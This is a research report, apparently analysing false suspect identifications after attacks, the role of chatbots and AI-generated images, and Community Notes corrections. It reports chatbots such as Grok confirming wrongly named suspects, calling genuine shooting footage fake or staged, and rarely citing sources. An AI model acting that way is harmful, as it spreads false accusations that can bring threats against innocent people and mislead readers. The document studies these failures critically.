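Grok did worst per answer partly because its answers were longest, with 19 claims on average. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the automated judge that checked the claims ran on two OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5, which ranked first. The human experts also agreed only moderately about which claims were false. Still, GPT-5.5's score suggests that a chatbot with web search can avoid most errors on established news.

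When NewsGuard ran its audit again in January 2026, 11 chatbots together repeated false claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The claims change with each audit, so the fall from 35% may not mean that the chatbots improved. If the new audit used the same three styles of prompt, some of the errors came from deliberate attempts to produce them, and the chatbots would make errors less often on ordinary questions.

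Confirmation from even a much better chatbot would be weak evidence that a suspect's name is right, because most names that circulate early are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 such names are right, and a chatbot confirms all 10 along with 28% of the other 90, or about 25. About 70% of the names it confirms would then be wrong. Asking a second chatbot adds little if both draw on the same posts.

None of these tests was specifically about suspects, and the chatbots' developers have since released newer models. It remains unknown how often a current chatbot would confirm a false name an hour after an attack.

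### Who asks, and who sees the answer

Many people use Grok to check facts. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot, on X between February and September 2025. A later version of the study lowered the count to about 1.56 million.

Grok's answers come quickly but reach few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok typically replied in under three minutes. The median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. If the ten posts that CBS News found had each drawn the median number of views, they would have totaled about 440, compared with nearly 3 million for one human user's post about Mallinson. Replies under famous posts probably get more views than the median, but Grok still seems to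 have added little to the reach of that rumor.

A chatbot's answer may make people believe an accusation more firmly. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine over a stranger because they don't think of machines as partisan. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines. The experiment did not test what happens when a chatbot wrongly confirms that someone committed a murder, though the same trust could harm an innocent person.

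People also quote AI answers as proof. NewsGuard found that pro-Kremlin accounts cited a Google AI summary to support the false claim that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian blacklist.

Readers often cannot tell which sources an answer relies on. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. Grok declined to give a verdict on 2.1% of the posts it answered about and gave a mixed verdict on 20%.

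### Answers that corrected the record

In the Mallinson case, other Grok replies described the connection as unconfirmed or discredited. Those replies helped the users who received them, but because Grok gave opposite answers about the same man, people who wanted to accuse him could quote the replies that supported the accusation.

Across ordinary posts, Grok's record is better than its famous failures suggest. Wack and Warren cite the revised results of Renault and colleagues, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Agreement among the fact-checkers was low either because the posts were hard to judge or because the categories were too fine. Wack and Warren also found that Grok judged about half of the doubted posts to be true, so many of the people who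 ask are doubting something accurate, and a chatbot can reassure them.

Chatbots do best when someone has already checked the facts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, 560 times in 40 days during the war that began with the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. After a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, some users claimed that genuine footage came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced the key footage to the school, and Grok passed this on to users who asked. ASL19 selected replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its count doesn't measure how often Grok was right overall.

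Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking the major chatbots since February 2026 about claims it is about to publish fact-checks on. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving the wrong one. A correction that depends on a published fact-check usually comes too late for someone a crowd has misidentified within hours.

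### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

Chatbots also make the opposite mistake and reject real evidence. The day after Kirk died, Perplexity's X account told a user that he was still alive. Grok called the video of the shooting a meme edit with added effects, and CBS News found a dozen cases in which it claimed the next day that he was alive. Hany Farid analyzed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering. Some conspiracy theorists were already claiming that the shooting was staged and the video AI-generated.

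After the Bondi Beach shooting, Grok described verified footage of al Ahmed disarming the gunman as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree, and suggested it might be staged. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok also identified him in a photograph as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, citing CNN among its sources. Dismissing real footage can reinforce a false identification, and vice versa, because such footage is often the best evidence of who was at a scene, and people who reject it are left with whatever name is circulating.

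Questions about whether a picture is real make up only about 5% of the answered requests that Wack and Warren studied. They matter more after an attack, when footage may be the only public evidence.

### What the companies did after each failure

X did not respond to press inquiries in most of these cases, including those about the wrong name in 2024 and about Mallinson. The 2024 summaries carried a notice that Grok can make mistakes. Futurism found that the replies naming Mallinson seemed to have disappeared, while replies claiming that Kirk had survived were still up. After the Bondi Beach shooting, Grok corrected at least one of its posts, according to ARY News' *Grok falsely identifies hero of Bondi Beach shooting*. In the Minnesota case, the doctor's employer had to issue the correction.

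Google's false summary about the person who had questioned Kirk was gone by the next morning. A Google spokesperson told CBS News that its systems might have misread web content. Google told NewsGuard that the summary about the Ukrainian blacklist had violated its policies and that it was taking action. Perplexity said its X bot lacked improvements the company had made elsewhere, and later removed the bot from X.

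xAI has gone the other way and made checks easier to request. Somatirtha, in *Elon Musk’s Grok Adds Fact-Check Button to Fight Viral Misinformation*, describes an icon that lets users check a post without typing a question. Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. That may reduce the number of wrong answers after an attack, but it also denies most users the right ones.

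## Whether generated images spread accusations faster

Few people saw Grok's replies about Michael Mallinson, but a generated picture can be part of the accusation itself, so everyone who sees the post sees the picture. The argument that such pictures make accusations spread faster has four premises:

1. Images make rumors spread more.
2. AI makes suitable images cheaper.
3. The added images cause more accusations, or earlier ones.
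4. Corrections do not speed up to match.

Generated images increase an accusation's reach before correction only if all four conditions hold. For example, cheaper pictures would matter little if users could have attached a real photograph that worked just as well. There is good evidence that AI has made pictures cheaper and some evidence that pictures help rumors spread, but researchers have barely studied whether the extra pictures cause extra accusations.

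### Photographs in the Boston rumors

At 7:17pm on the day of the Boston Marathon bombing, a Twitter user wrote that an eight-year-old girl had been killed while running the race, though the eight-year-old who died was a boy. The tweet got two retweets. Four minutes later, another user posted the claim with a photograph of a young girl in a race and got 555 retweets. Maddock and colleagues found that at least 82% of the tweets in a later surge of the rumor included the picture. At the peak, users sent 2,266 false tweets in ten minutes.

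The jump from 2 to 555 is a poor measure of the photograph's effect. Different people wrote the two tweets, and one may have had far more followers. The second tweet also added a farewell to the girl, which may have led people to share it. And because the researchers chose a rumor that had spread widely, they were bound to find a version that many people shared.

Pictures seem to have played a smaller role in another false rumor from the same evening, that a man who had planned to propose to his girlfriend after the race had found her dead. The rumor began as text, and text-only tweets made up most of its highest peak. Within an hour, users started attaching a Boston Globe photograph of a man comforting an injured woman, and tweets with that photograph made up most of a second burst. The first correction about the photograph came hours before the picture was most widely shared, but had little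 visible effect.

Both rumors had a moving photograph, but the one about the girl produced 93,353 tweets, while the one about the proposal produced 3,371. Other factors matter more than whatever a photograph adds. Pictures of Sunil Tripathi had been available for hours before a false report about police radio made the accusation against him spread widely.

Maddock and colleagues say that linked content seemed to help both rumors and corrections spread, but that they cannot claim it drove the conversation. Both photographs were real and unaltered. Users had given them a false story, which anyone could do in 2013.

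### Do pictures make a claim more believable?

Experiments can separate the effect of a picture from the effect of the person who posts it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues showed people celebrity names, each with a claim that the person was alive or that the person was dead, and asked them to judge quickly whether the claim was true. Some names came with a photograph that gave no evidence about the claim. People in such experiments judge claims to be true more often when a related picture appears beside them.

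The effect is small. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, cite an average of 0.23 standard deviations across earlier experiments, enough to move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also cite a study that found the effect for positive claims but not for negative ones, so it may not apply to accusations of murder.

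Their own four experiments found no effect of pictures on belief. In the first, 87 students at the University of Oslo rated 60 statements on subjects such as education, health and politics from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Each statement appeared with or without a picture, and with an expert source, an unqualified one or none. Later experiments used imitation social media posts. People believed a statement more if it came from a credible source or if they had seen it before, and these two effects added together. However, the researchers had planned their samples to detect effects about twice as large as 0.23 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a small effect of pictures.

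The pictures in these experiments were decorative, such as a photograph of macadamia nuts beside a claim about them, whereas a sharpened face beside a named man's portrait looks like proof. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Participants rated AI-made images attached to false headlines for realism, surprise and how strongly they supported the headline. People were more likely to believe a headline when they found its image realistic and saw it as strong evidence. But the same people supplied the ratings and the beliefs, so believing a headline could have made its image seem more convincing, just as someone who already believes that a man is guilty may be convinced by a poor picture of him.

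People's willingness to share a picture may also not match their belief in it. In *Effect of visual imagery in COVID-19 social media posts on users' perception*, the type of imagery changed participants' emotions but not their willingness to engage with a post. The measure of engagement was crude because it counted the ways someone would engage, such as liking or sharing, rather than how likely they were to do so.

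The strong effects of sources and repetition fit the case histories. Posts in Boston and Bend spread a false name by attributing it to the police. A generated face might also gain credibility through repetition, since it can appear in someone's feed a dozen times in one evening during a manhunt. *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, from American Friends of Tel Aviv University, describes an experiment in which people found images more credible if they had seen them before, whether the images were real or AI-made.

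### Cheaper pictures, and the real ones that were already free

AI has clearly made pictures easier to make. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* notes that making a still image with AI takes no technical expertise, and describes a consensus among researchers that quality has also risen. Viewers often can't tell these images from photographs. In Pavão's (2025) *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people sorted pictures into real and AI-generated and were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pavão chose difficult cases, so people would probably do better with an average fake, such as a picture with a leg merged into a gun.

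The best evidence on how often people use generated images to mislead comes from Community Notes on X. Users write notes under posts they consider misleading, and a note becomes visible to everyone once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used notes written between January 2021 and January 2026 to collect about 150,000 posts with misleading pictures or videos. They sorted the posts with keywords and an AI model, then checked 600 by hand. The automatic labels matched the hand labels for 87% to 95% of posts, depending on the category.

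| Kind of misleading post | Share of image posts (about 66,000) | Share of video posts (about 86,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

The number of AI-generated images rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025, often jumping after a company released a popular new tool. Some of the rise may have occurred because more people wrote notes or because note writers became more alert to AI.

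Even so, miscaptioned images outnumber AI-generated ones by almost four to one. People who want to mislead usually find a real picture good enough, like the user who attached a Virginia mugshot to the Bend shooting. Generated images have a clearer advantage when no suitable photograph exists, as in Minneapolis, where nobody could have found a real picture of the agent at the scene without his mask. The premise that AI makes suitable images easier to get is therefore strongest when the culprit was masked or badly filmed, and weak when an accuser only needs a face to put beside a name.

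### Whether AI posts spread further

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025 that each had at least one Community Note rated helpful. Based on the notes, an AI model classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as containing AI-generated material.

The researchers first compared average engagement, then used a statistical model to compare posts that were alike in topic, tone, media type, month and account characteristics. The model gives a coefficient β for AI-generated posts, and the percentage difference in engagement is e^β − 1. For reposts, β is 0.148, which means AI-generated posts got about 16% more reposts than similar posts that were not AI-generated.

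| Measure | AI-generated posts compared with others | After allowing for other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |
| Impressions (times X displayed the post) | +40.2% | +12.3% |

Most of the raw advantage in views disappeared once the researchers controlled for the differences. With the remaining 12% advantage, an accusation that would otherwise get 500,000 views would get about 560,000.

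That figure may understate the effect of a generated picture, because the model compares AI posts with other posts that have the same type of media. An accuser who adds a generated face turns a text post into an image post, and image posts got 30% more reposts than posts without media. Combining the two coefficients gives e^(0.148 + 0.263), or about 1.5, so an AI image post got roughly 50% more reposts than a comparable text post without AI. But image posts also got fewer impressions on X than text posts, after controlling for the other variables in the model.

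Drolsbach and colleagues also report that 77% of AI-generated posts were rated low in believability, compared with 62% of the other posts. The ratings came from an AI model that had been told that note writers had called every post misleading. Three people who checked the model's judgments on pairs of posts agreed with it 83% of the time, its weakest result. If the ratings are roughly right, many people shared AI posts because they were funny or striking. Entertainment accounted for 19% of AI posts and 10% of the others. Unlike a widely shared joke, which does little harm, a false accusation does harm mainly when some readers believe it.

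### What 1.56 means

Chrysidis and colleagues measured spread differently. They added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called a post viral if it was in the top 1% for its month. They then divided each category's share of the viral posts by its share of all the posts:

virality share = (share of viral posts) / (share of all posts)

A value of 1 means a category goes viral as often as the number of posts in it would predict. AI-generated images averaged 1.56, edited images 1.02 and miscaptioned images 0.91. AI-generated videos averaged 1.25.

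The table shows what this means for 10,000 misleading image posts, of which 100 are viral.

| Kind of image | Posts | Viral posts if all kinds did equally well | Viral posts at the measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 6,020 | 60 | 55 |
| Edited | 2,330 | 23 | 24 |
| AI-generated | 1,630 | 16 | 25 |

An AI-generated image had about a 1.56% chance of going viral, compared with 0.91% for a miscaptioned one, but more than half of the viral images were miscaptioned. The last column adds up to slightly more than 100 because the ratios are averages over months with different mixes of posts.

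The 1.56 ratio compares misleading posts only with one another. It doesn't measure speed, and it doesn't mean that an AI image gets 56% more views. It also rests on few viral posts. If the 66,000 image posts were spread evenly over the 33 months from May 2023 to January 2026, there would be about 2,000 a month, of which about 20 would be viral. A ratio of 1.56 would then mean five AI images among those 20 instead of three. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that the monthly figures fluctuate because the numbers are so small, but AI images were over-represented in most months.

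The definition of "viral" also mostly measures likes, because it adds up likes, reposts and replies, and the average post in Drolsbach and colleagues' data had about 10,000 likes and 1,400 reposts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts relied on likes more than miscaptioned posts did, while miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts. Reposts carry an accusation directly to new readers, and replies are where people add names, addresses and supposed matches. So a real picture with a false caption may be a more effective way to accuse someone than a generated image.

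### Why these studies say little about accusations

Neither study counts accusations. Drolsbach and colleagues sorted posts by topic, and their "crime" category would include a false name after a shooting along with every other misleading post about crime. Chrysidis and colleagues sorted only by how the picture misleads. Their results might mostly reflect pictures of politicians and celebrities, which people share for different reasons than they share accusations.

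Both studies also cover only posts that somebody wrote a note about, which could make AI posts seem to spread further than they do. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average. Suppose that note writers tend to notice a small account's post only after it reaches 100,000 views, but a famous account's post at 20,000. The AI posts in the collection would then have more views on average, even if AI posts as a whole spread no further than others.

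Chrysidis and colleagues could not include deleted posts or posts from suspended accounts. This omission matters for accusations because people have good reason to delete a false one after the police name someone else. Their collection also includes posts whose notes never became visible, so some may not have been misleading.

Neither study can show that AI caused the extra engagement, because people may use AI for the subjects that already interest others most. Drolsbach and colleagues, who describe their results as observational, could control for topic but not for how gripping a particular story was.

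Evidence from Reddit is mixed. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) used software to label 5,660 posts from five forums as misinformation, AI-generated, both or neither. Misinformation without AI images had the highest average score, about 35,600, compared with 23,000 for misinformation with AI images and 1,800 for AI images alone. But posts that combined the two belonged to longer chains of reposts, averaging 27 posts compared with 2.6 for misinformation alone.

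The long chains are weak evidence that AI images help false claims last. The software that labeled misinformation disagreed with human reviewers about a fifth of the time. A longer chain has more posts that the software could mislabel, so a chain could be labeled misinformation because it is long. The chains that combined AI images with misinformation also took about a week to reach their fastest resharing. By then, the police had named the right person in every recent manhunt where the delay is known.

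### Is there a shortage of false accusations?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) doubt that easier production matters much, because they think demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. More supply would increase the spread only if people wanted false claims they could not find, or if false claims were scarce, and they see no evidence of either. Anyone can already invent a story easily, most false posts go unnoticed, and people who seek out misinformation find plenty. Attention is also finite, so an extra false post mostly competes with the others.

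They also doubt that better quality would change much. People have long been able to make convincing fakes with Photoshop, and fact-checkers struggle more with real pictures taken out of context. They estimate that, because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. The Community Notes figures support part of this argument, since miscaptioned pictures were still the largest category in early 2026.

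Two later pieces extend the case to elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the large effects people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In *Generative AI and elections*, they stress again that human demand deserves more worry than the technology.

The argument is weaker for a manhunt than for an election. For a few hours or days, a very large number of people want to know who the suspect is, and nobody can tell them. This is close to the unmet demand under which Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that more supply would matter. Their estimate of 20 to 100 times concerns the balance of information across a whole society, but an innocent person can receive death threats without that balance changing, even when most people are reading accurate news.

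The argument holds up better for names than for faces. Crowds produced false names in Boston, Southport and Bend without generated images, so names were not scarce, but faces were scarce in the cases with a masked culprit. Generated pictures may therefore mainly give people a face to search for that they would otherwise lack, and this may change who they accuse more than whether they accuse anyone. If attention is as limited as Simon, Altay and Mercier say, a crowd that settles on a man who resembles a generated face may have less time to accuse someone else.

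Community Notes data could help test whether demand or supply limits the number of misleading images. If demand is the limit, AI images should replace other misleading images and leave the total about the same, but if supply was the limit, the total should grow. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images rose while edited images stayed roughly stable and miscaptioned images remained the largest group, which looks more like growth than replacement. But the total in the data also depends on how many people write notes, so researchers would first have to separate changes in the number of note writers from changes in the number of misleading images.

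The replies to the skeptics rest mainly on experiments, such as the one on realistic images and false headlines, that test whether people believe a claim, not how far it spreads. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, write that generative AI can help people detect false claims as well as produce them quickly. Simon, Altay and Mercier also expect AI to help journalists, and they limit their conclusions to wealthy democracies with strong news media. The killings in India that followed WhatsApp rumors did not happen under those conditions.

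### Whether corrections keep up

On X, the median AI-generated image went 11.7 hours before someone wrote a first corrective note, about two hours longer than the median miscaptioned image. If views arrived at a constant rate, a post with 12% more views and a 24% longer wait would get about 40% more views before its first note. That estimate is too high, because posts gain most of their views early and the extra hours add fewer.

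A note can also correct the picture without addressing the accusation. Raters agreed on a note slightly more often for AI-generated images than for miscaptioned ones, which Chrysidis and colleagues attribute partly to visible flaws that make a fake easy to confirm. But a reader who learns that a face is AI-generated still doesn't know whether the man named beside it was at the scene. Some readers may even conclude that the picture was an honest attempt to show a guilty man.

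### The AI cases and the earlier ones

The accusation against Steve Grove is the only case in which a generated face probably led to an innocent person being named. The table compares it with accusations that are not known to have depended on generated images.

| Measure of harm | Accusations without a known role for generated images | Minneapolis, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first false name | About 5 hours in Southport; same day for Mallinson and in Bend; 2 days for Kharbouch; about 77 hours for Tripathi | Same day |
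| People falsely accused | At least two each in Boston, at Brown and in Twin Falls | At least two men with one name |
| Reach before correction | Unknown; one post about Mallinson had nearly 3 million views | Unknown; the publisher received thousands of hostile posts |
| Severity | From abusive messages to death threats, riots and killings | Threats to the gun-shop owner and his family; loss of his Facebook account |

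Minneapolis does not stand out as worse on any of the four measures. The accusation came quickly, but people had named the wrong suspects just as fast using text alone. The worst violence followed text messages and miscaptioned video.

The best evidence that generated images speed up accusations comes from comparing Minneapolis with Brown, because the culprit's face was covered in both cases. At Brown, the accusation against Kharbouch began two days after the attack, whereas in Minneapolis a name was circulating by the same evening. A generated face may have saved users the time of searching for someone with the right build and walk. However, the Minneapolis crowd also had close video of the agent and knew which agency he worked for, and many people were angry that officials would not name him.

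### A study that would settle the question

The simplest part of such a study would be an experiment in which researchers invent a crime, use photographs of volunteers who agreed to play suspects, and show participants a realistic feed. Each participant would see the same accusation as text alone, or with a blurry still, an AI-sharpened version of that still, or an unrelated real portrait. The researchers would ask participants whether they thought the accused person was guilty and whether they would share the post. Comparing responses to the sharpened still and the real portrait would show whether AI has any effect beyond that of a miscaptioned photograph.

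To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on belief of 0.23 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 300 participants for each version. Detecting an effect on sharing would take more participants. If 10% of people would share the text version and a picture raised that to 11.6%, a 16% increase, the experiment would need about 5,900 for each version.

An experiment with one post cannot show whether a crowd accuses more people or accuses them sooner. To find out, researchers would have to follow real manhunts chosen by a fixed rule, such as including every attack in which the police are looking for an unidentified suspect. They would save every post that names or shows a suspect, whether or not anyone wrote a note about it. They would also record when the first false name and the first generated image each appeared, how many people users accused, and how many views each accusation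 had before a correction.

A study that only followed manhunts could not easily isolate the tools' effect, because people use them most in the hardest cases, where a crowd would probably make more mistakes anyway. AI companies could remove this problem by refusing to sharpen or unmask the suspect's face in a randomly chosen half of manhunts. All the major companies would have to take part, because users could otherwise switch to another tool. Even then, people could run freely available models on their own computers. If crowds named an innocent person in 40% of manhunts without the tools and 60% with them, the study would need about 95 manhunts of each kind, which could take years even if many countries joined.

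A simpler study would extend the Minneapolis comparison to every manhunt, recording only when the first generated face and the first false name appeared. If false names often followed within an hour of a face and belonged to people who resembled it, the case for a causal link would be much stronger. Researchers would have to start saving posts as soon as an attack happens, because accusers may delete them once the police name someone else.

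## What corrections and platform rules achieve

The most visible correction on X is a Community Note, which appears under the post it corrects. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and they usually need hours to agree on one, by which time a manhunt may be over. Platforms have also tried slowing down sharing and removing posts, and police can end some rumors by naming the real suspect.

### How a note gets under a post

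According to Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, volunteers for X's Community Notes need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number. They start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. A writer marks a post as misleading or not misleading and explains why. Raters then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if it calls the post misleading and raters with different points of view find it helpful. The note's status can change for two weeks, then X locks it.

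X doesn't simply count votes, because a large political group could then outvote a small one. Its program, which X publishes along with the data, tries to predict every rating:

predicted rating = μ + u + n + v × w

Here μ is the average of all ratings, u is how generous the rater tends to be, v is the rater's viewpoint and w is the note's slant. The program infers viewpoints from how people rated earlier notes, without asking about their politics. The product v × w accounts for people liking a note because it suits their side. The remaining number, n, is the note's helpfulness score. In early 2023, a note needed a score of at least 0.40, according to Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*

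Suppose the average rating is 0.4 and two equally generous groups of raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If the −1 group gives a note 1 and the +1 group gives it 0, the equation fits when n is 0.1 and w is −0.5. X doesn't show the note because the program attributes the first group's approval to the note's slant. If both groups give a note 0.9 on average, n is 0.5 and X shows it.

Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that a note with few ratings is also at a disadvantage because the program applies a fixed penalty that pulls every score toward zero. Only more ratings can overcome this penalty. A note therefore needs enough ratings from people who usually disagree with each other, which are probably hardest to get after an attack that each side blames on the other.

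Most Community Notes are never displayed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that raters reached a verdict, favorable or not, on only 11.5% of about 1.8 million notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X displayed 10% of the 437,396 notes in its data, and that 30% of the displayed notes later disappeared as their status changed.

Some notes disappear because people organize to vote them down. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that raters found helpful after about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote against the note, which lost its helpful status within about a day. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. People determined to accuse someone could organize against a correction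 in the same way.

Accusers can also word a post so that it seems to need no note. Several people who named Mustapha Kharbouch after the Brown shooting added that they were not calling him the gunman. Raters can reject a note because the post expresses only an opinion, and someone had raised this objection on about two-thirds of the posts Razuvayevskaya and colleagues studied. Even so, 14% of those posts ended up with a displayed note, compared with 5% of the others, probably because widely seen posts attract both objections and raters.

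### Whether a note arrives in time

Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median wait for a first note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images, 9.4 for miscaptioned ones and 8.5 for edited ones. These times run only until someone writes a note, which readers can't see until raters approve it. About 30% of the posts with AI images ever got a verdict on a note, including verdicts of "not helpful". If the 69% of notes rated helpful is a share of notes with verdicts, only about a fifth of the posts with AI images ever displayed a note.

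The rumor about Sunil Tripathi peaked about seven hours after the first unqualified accusation, and the FBI settled it after about eleven by naming the real suspects, the Tsarnaev brothers. If a note on that accusation had taken 11.7 hours to write, it would have appeared at about 7:30 in the morning, about fifty minutes after the FBI's announcement, and raters would then have needed more time. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that helpful notes took a median of 6.2 hours to be rated helpful, and that the median post waited 15.3 hours for its first helpful note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports similar delays for health posts, with a median of 10.4 hours until the first note and another 7.2 for voting.

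The comparison is somewhat unfair to Community Notes, because volunteers would probably notice an accusation in a famous manhunt sooner than an average misleading post. The note about Jacqueline Kennedy took only three hours. But most of the false tweets about Tripathi came from people repeating or rewriting the claim, and a note on one tweet would not have appeared on the others. X now automatically adds notes to other posts with the same image or link. This helps when everyone shares one picture, but it doesn't work for a name in plain text, and it may miss versions of a face that users generate themselves.

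In the first hours, there may also be no way to prove that the accused person is innocent. A volunteer can still write in a note that the police have not named anyone and link to the latest police statement. Such a note would have been accurate and useful on the post about Bend that claimed police confirmation.

### What a note does once it appears

In an early experiment by X, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post than people who did not. Chuai, Tian and colleagues then used 30,267 English-language tweets from July 2021 to April 2023 to test whether X's introduction of notes had reduced the spread of misleading posts overall. At first the notes seemed to work. After X made them visible across the United States, misleading tweets with displayed notes got 35.5% fewer retweets than expected from the trend in misleading tweets without them.

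But tweets that volunteers had judged accurate fell by a similar amount, 39.5%, though they carried no warning, so something else on the platform had probably changed. When the researchers compared noted tweets with accurate ones, they found no significant effect from the notes. They suspected that the notes came too late. A typical tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes, and the fastest note in their data took just over 80 minutes to appear. The average note took more than two days.

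Later researchers followed individual posts over time. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) estimated that a displayed note cut further reposts by 62% and raised the odds that the author would delete the post by 103%. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, about 18% would do so after a note.

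Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a displayed note. For each noted post, they combined several posts without displayed notes into a comparison that had grown in the same way until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the gap that opened afterward. On average, a note reduced later reposts by 46%, likes by 44%, replies by 22% and views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 12% in reposts, 13% in likes, 7% in replies and 5.5% in views.

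The two sets of figures fit together as follows:

total reduction = reduction after the note × share of activity still to come

Dividing one by the other shows that about a quarter of reposts and about 40% of views came after the average note appeared. This table groups posts by how quickly the note arrived, and its last column uses the same calculation.

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
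|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | about 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | about 28% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | about 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

The figures show how one team could find no overall effect and others a large one. A total reduction of about 12% would have been hard to see in the roll-out study, whose estimates had wide margins of error. A note also helps someone falsely accused less than the fall in reposts suggests, because it barely reduces the post's views and only modestly reduces replies, where people add addresses and phone numbers. On the slowest posts, views and replies grew faster after the note, perhaps because it drew attention to an old post.

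Notes worked better on posts with pictures or videos than on text-only posts, and posts with notes about altered media showed some of the largest reductions. Slaughter and colleagues warn that these are associations, since posts with pictures may differ in other ways.

A post can spread widely even if it gets a Community Note. After the Charlie Kirk shooting, an X account with 2.3 million followers posted a video made from an AI-enhanced photograph of the suspect. Blaze Media's *AI chatbots share blame for confusion in wake of Charlie Kirk shooting*, retelling a CBS News report, says that a Community Note warned readers not to rely on the video to identify anyone. People shared the post thousands of times. We don't know how many of those shares came before the note, so we can't say whether the note failed or arrived late.

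Notes also seem to do little to stop people who post false claims from posting more, as *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports. An account that gets a note for naming one innocent person may well name another. A note is also not always the best format for a correction. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an experiment in which notes were better at correcting positive rumors, while links to related news articles were better at correcting negative ones, which would include most accusations.

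### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let people run AI programs that propose Community Notes, though human raters still decide which ones it displays. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for SpaceXAI, the company behind X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the largest of these programs wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026. When someone else also wrote a note on the same post, the program's note came first 60% of the time. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than it had before AI programs began writing them.

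The program finds posts through lists that X compiles from users' requests for notes and from replies such as "@grok is this true?". A post needs only one such signal to appear on the widest list. Half the posts on that list were less than about three hours old when they arrived, and a tenth were no more than nine minutes old. Posts on the narrowest list, which had the strongest evidence that people wanted a note, had a median age of ten hours on arrival. AI writers that can use the widest list could therefore cut hours from the wait for a first note.

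Writing notes quickly does not guarantee that they are displayed quickly. In an independent test, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings gave the AI notes better ratings, yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, largely because it released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. Where both kinds of note existed, 66% of the human notes were written first, and the AI notes then collected fewer ratings. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

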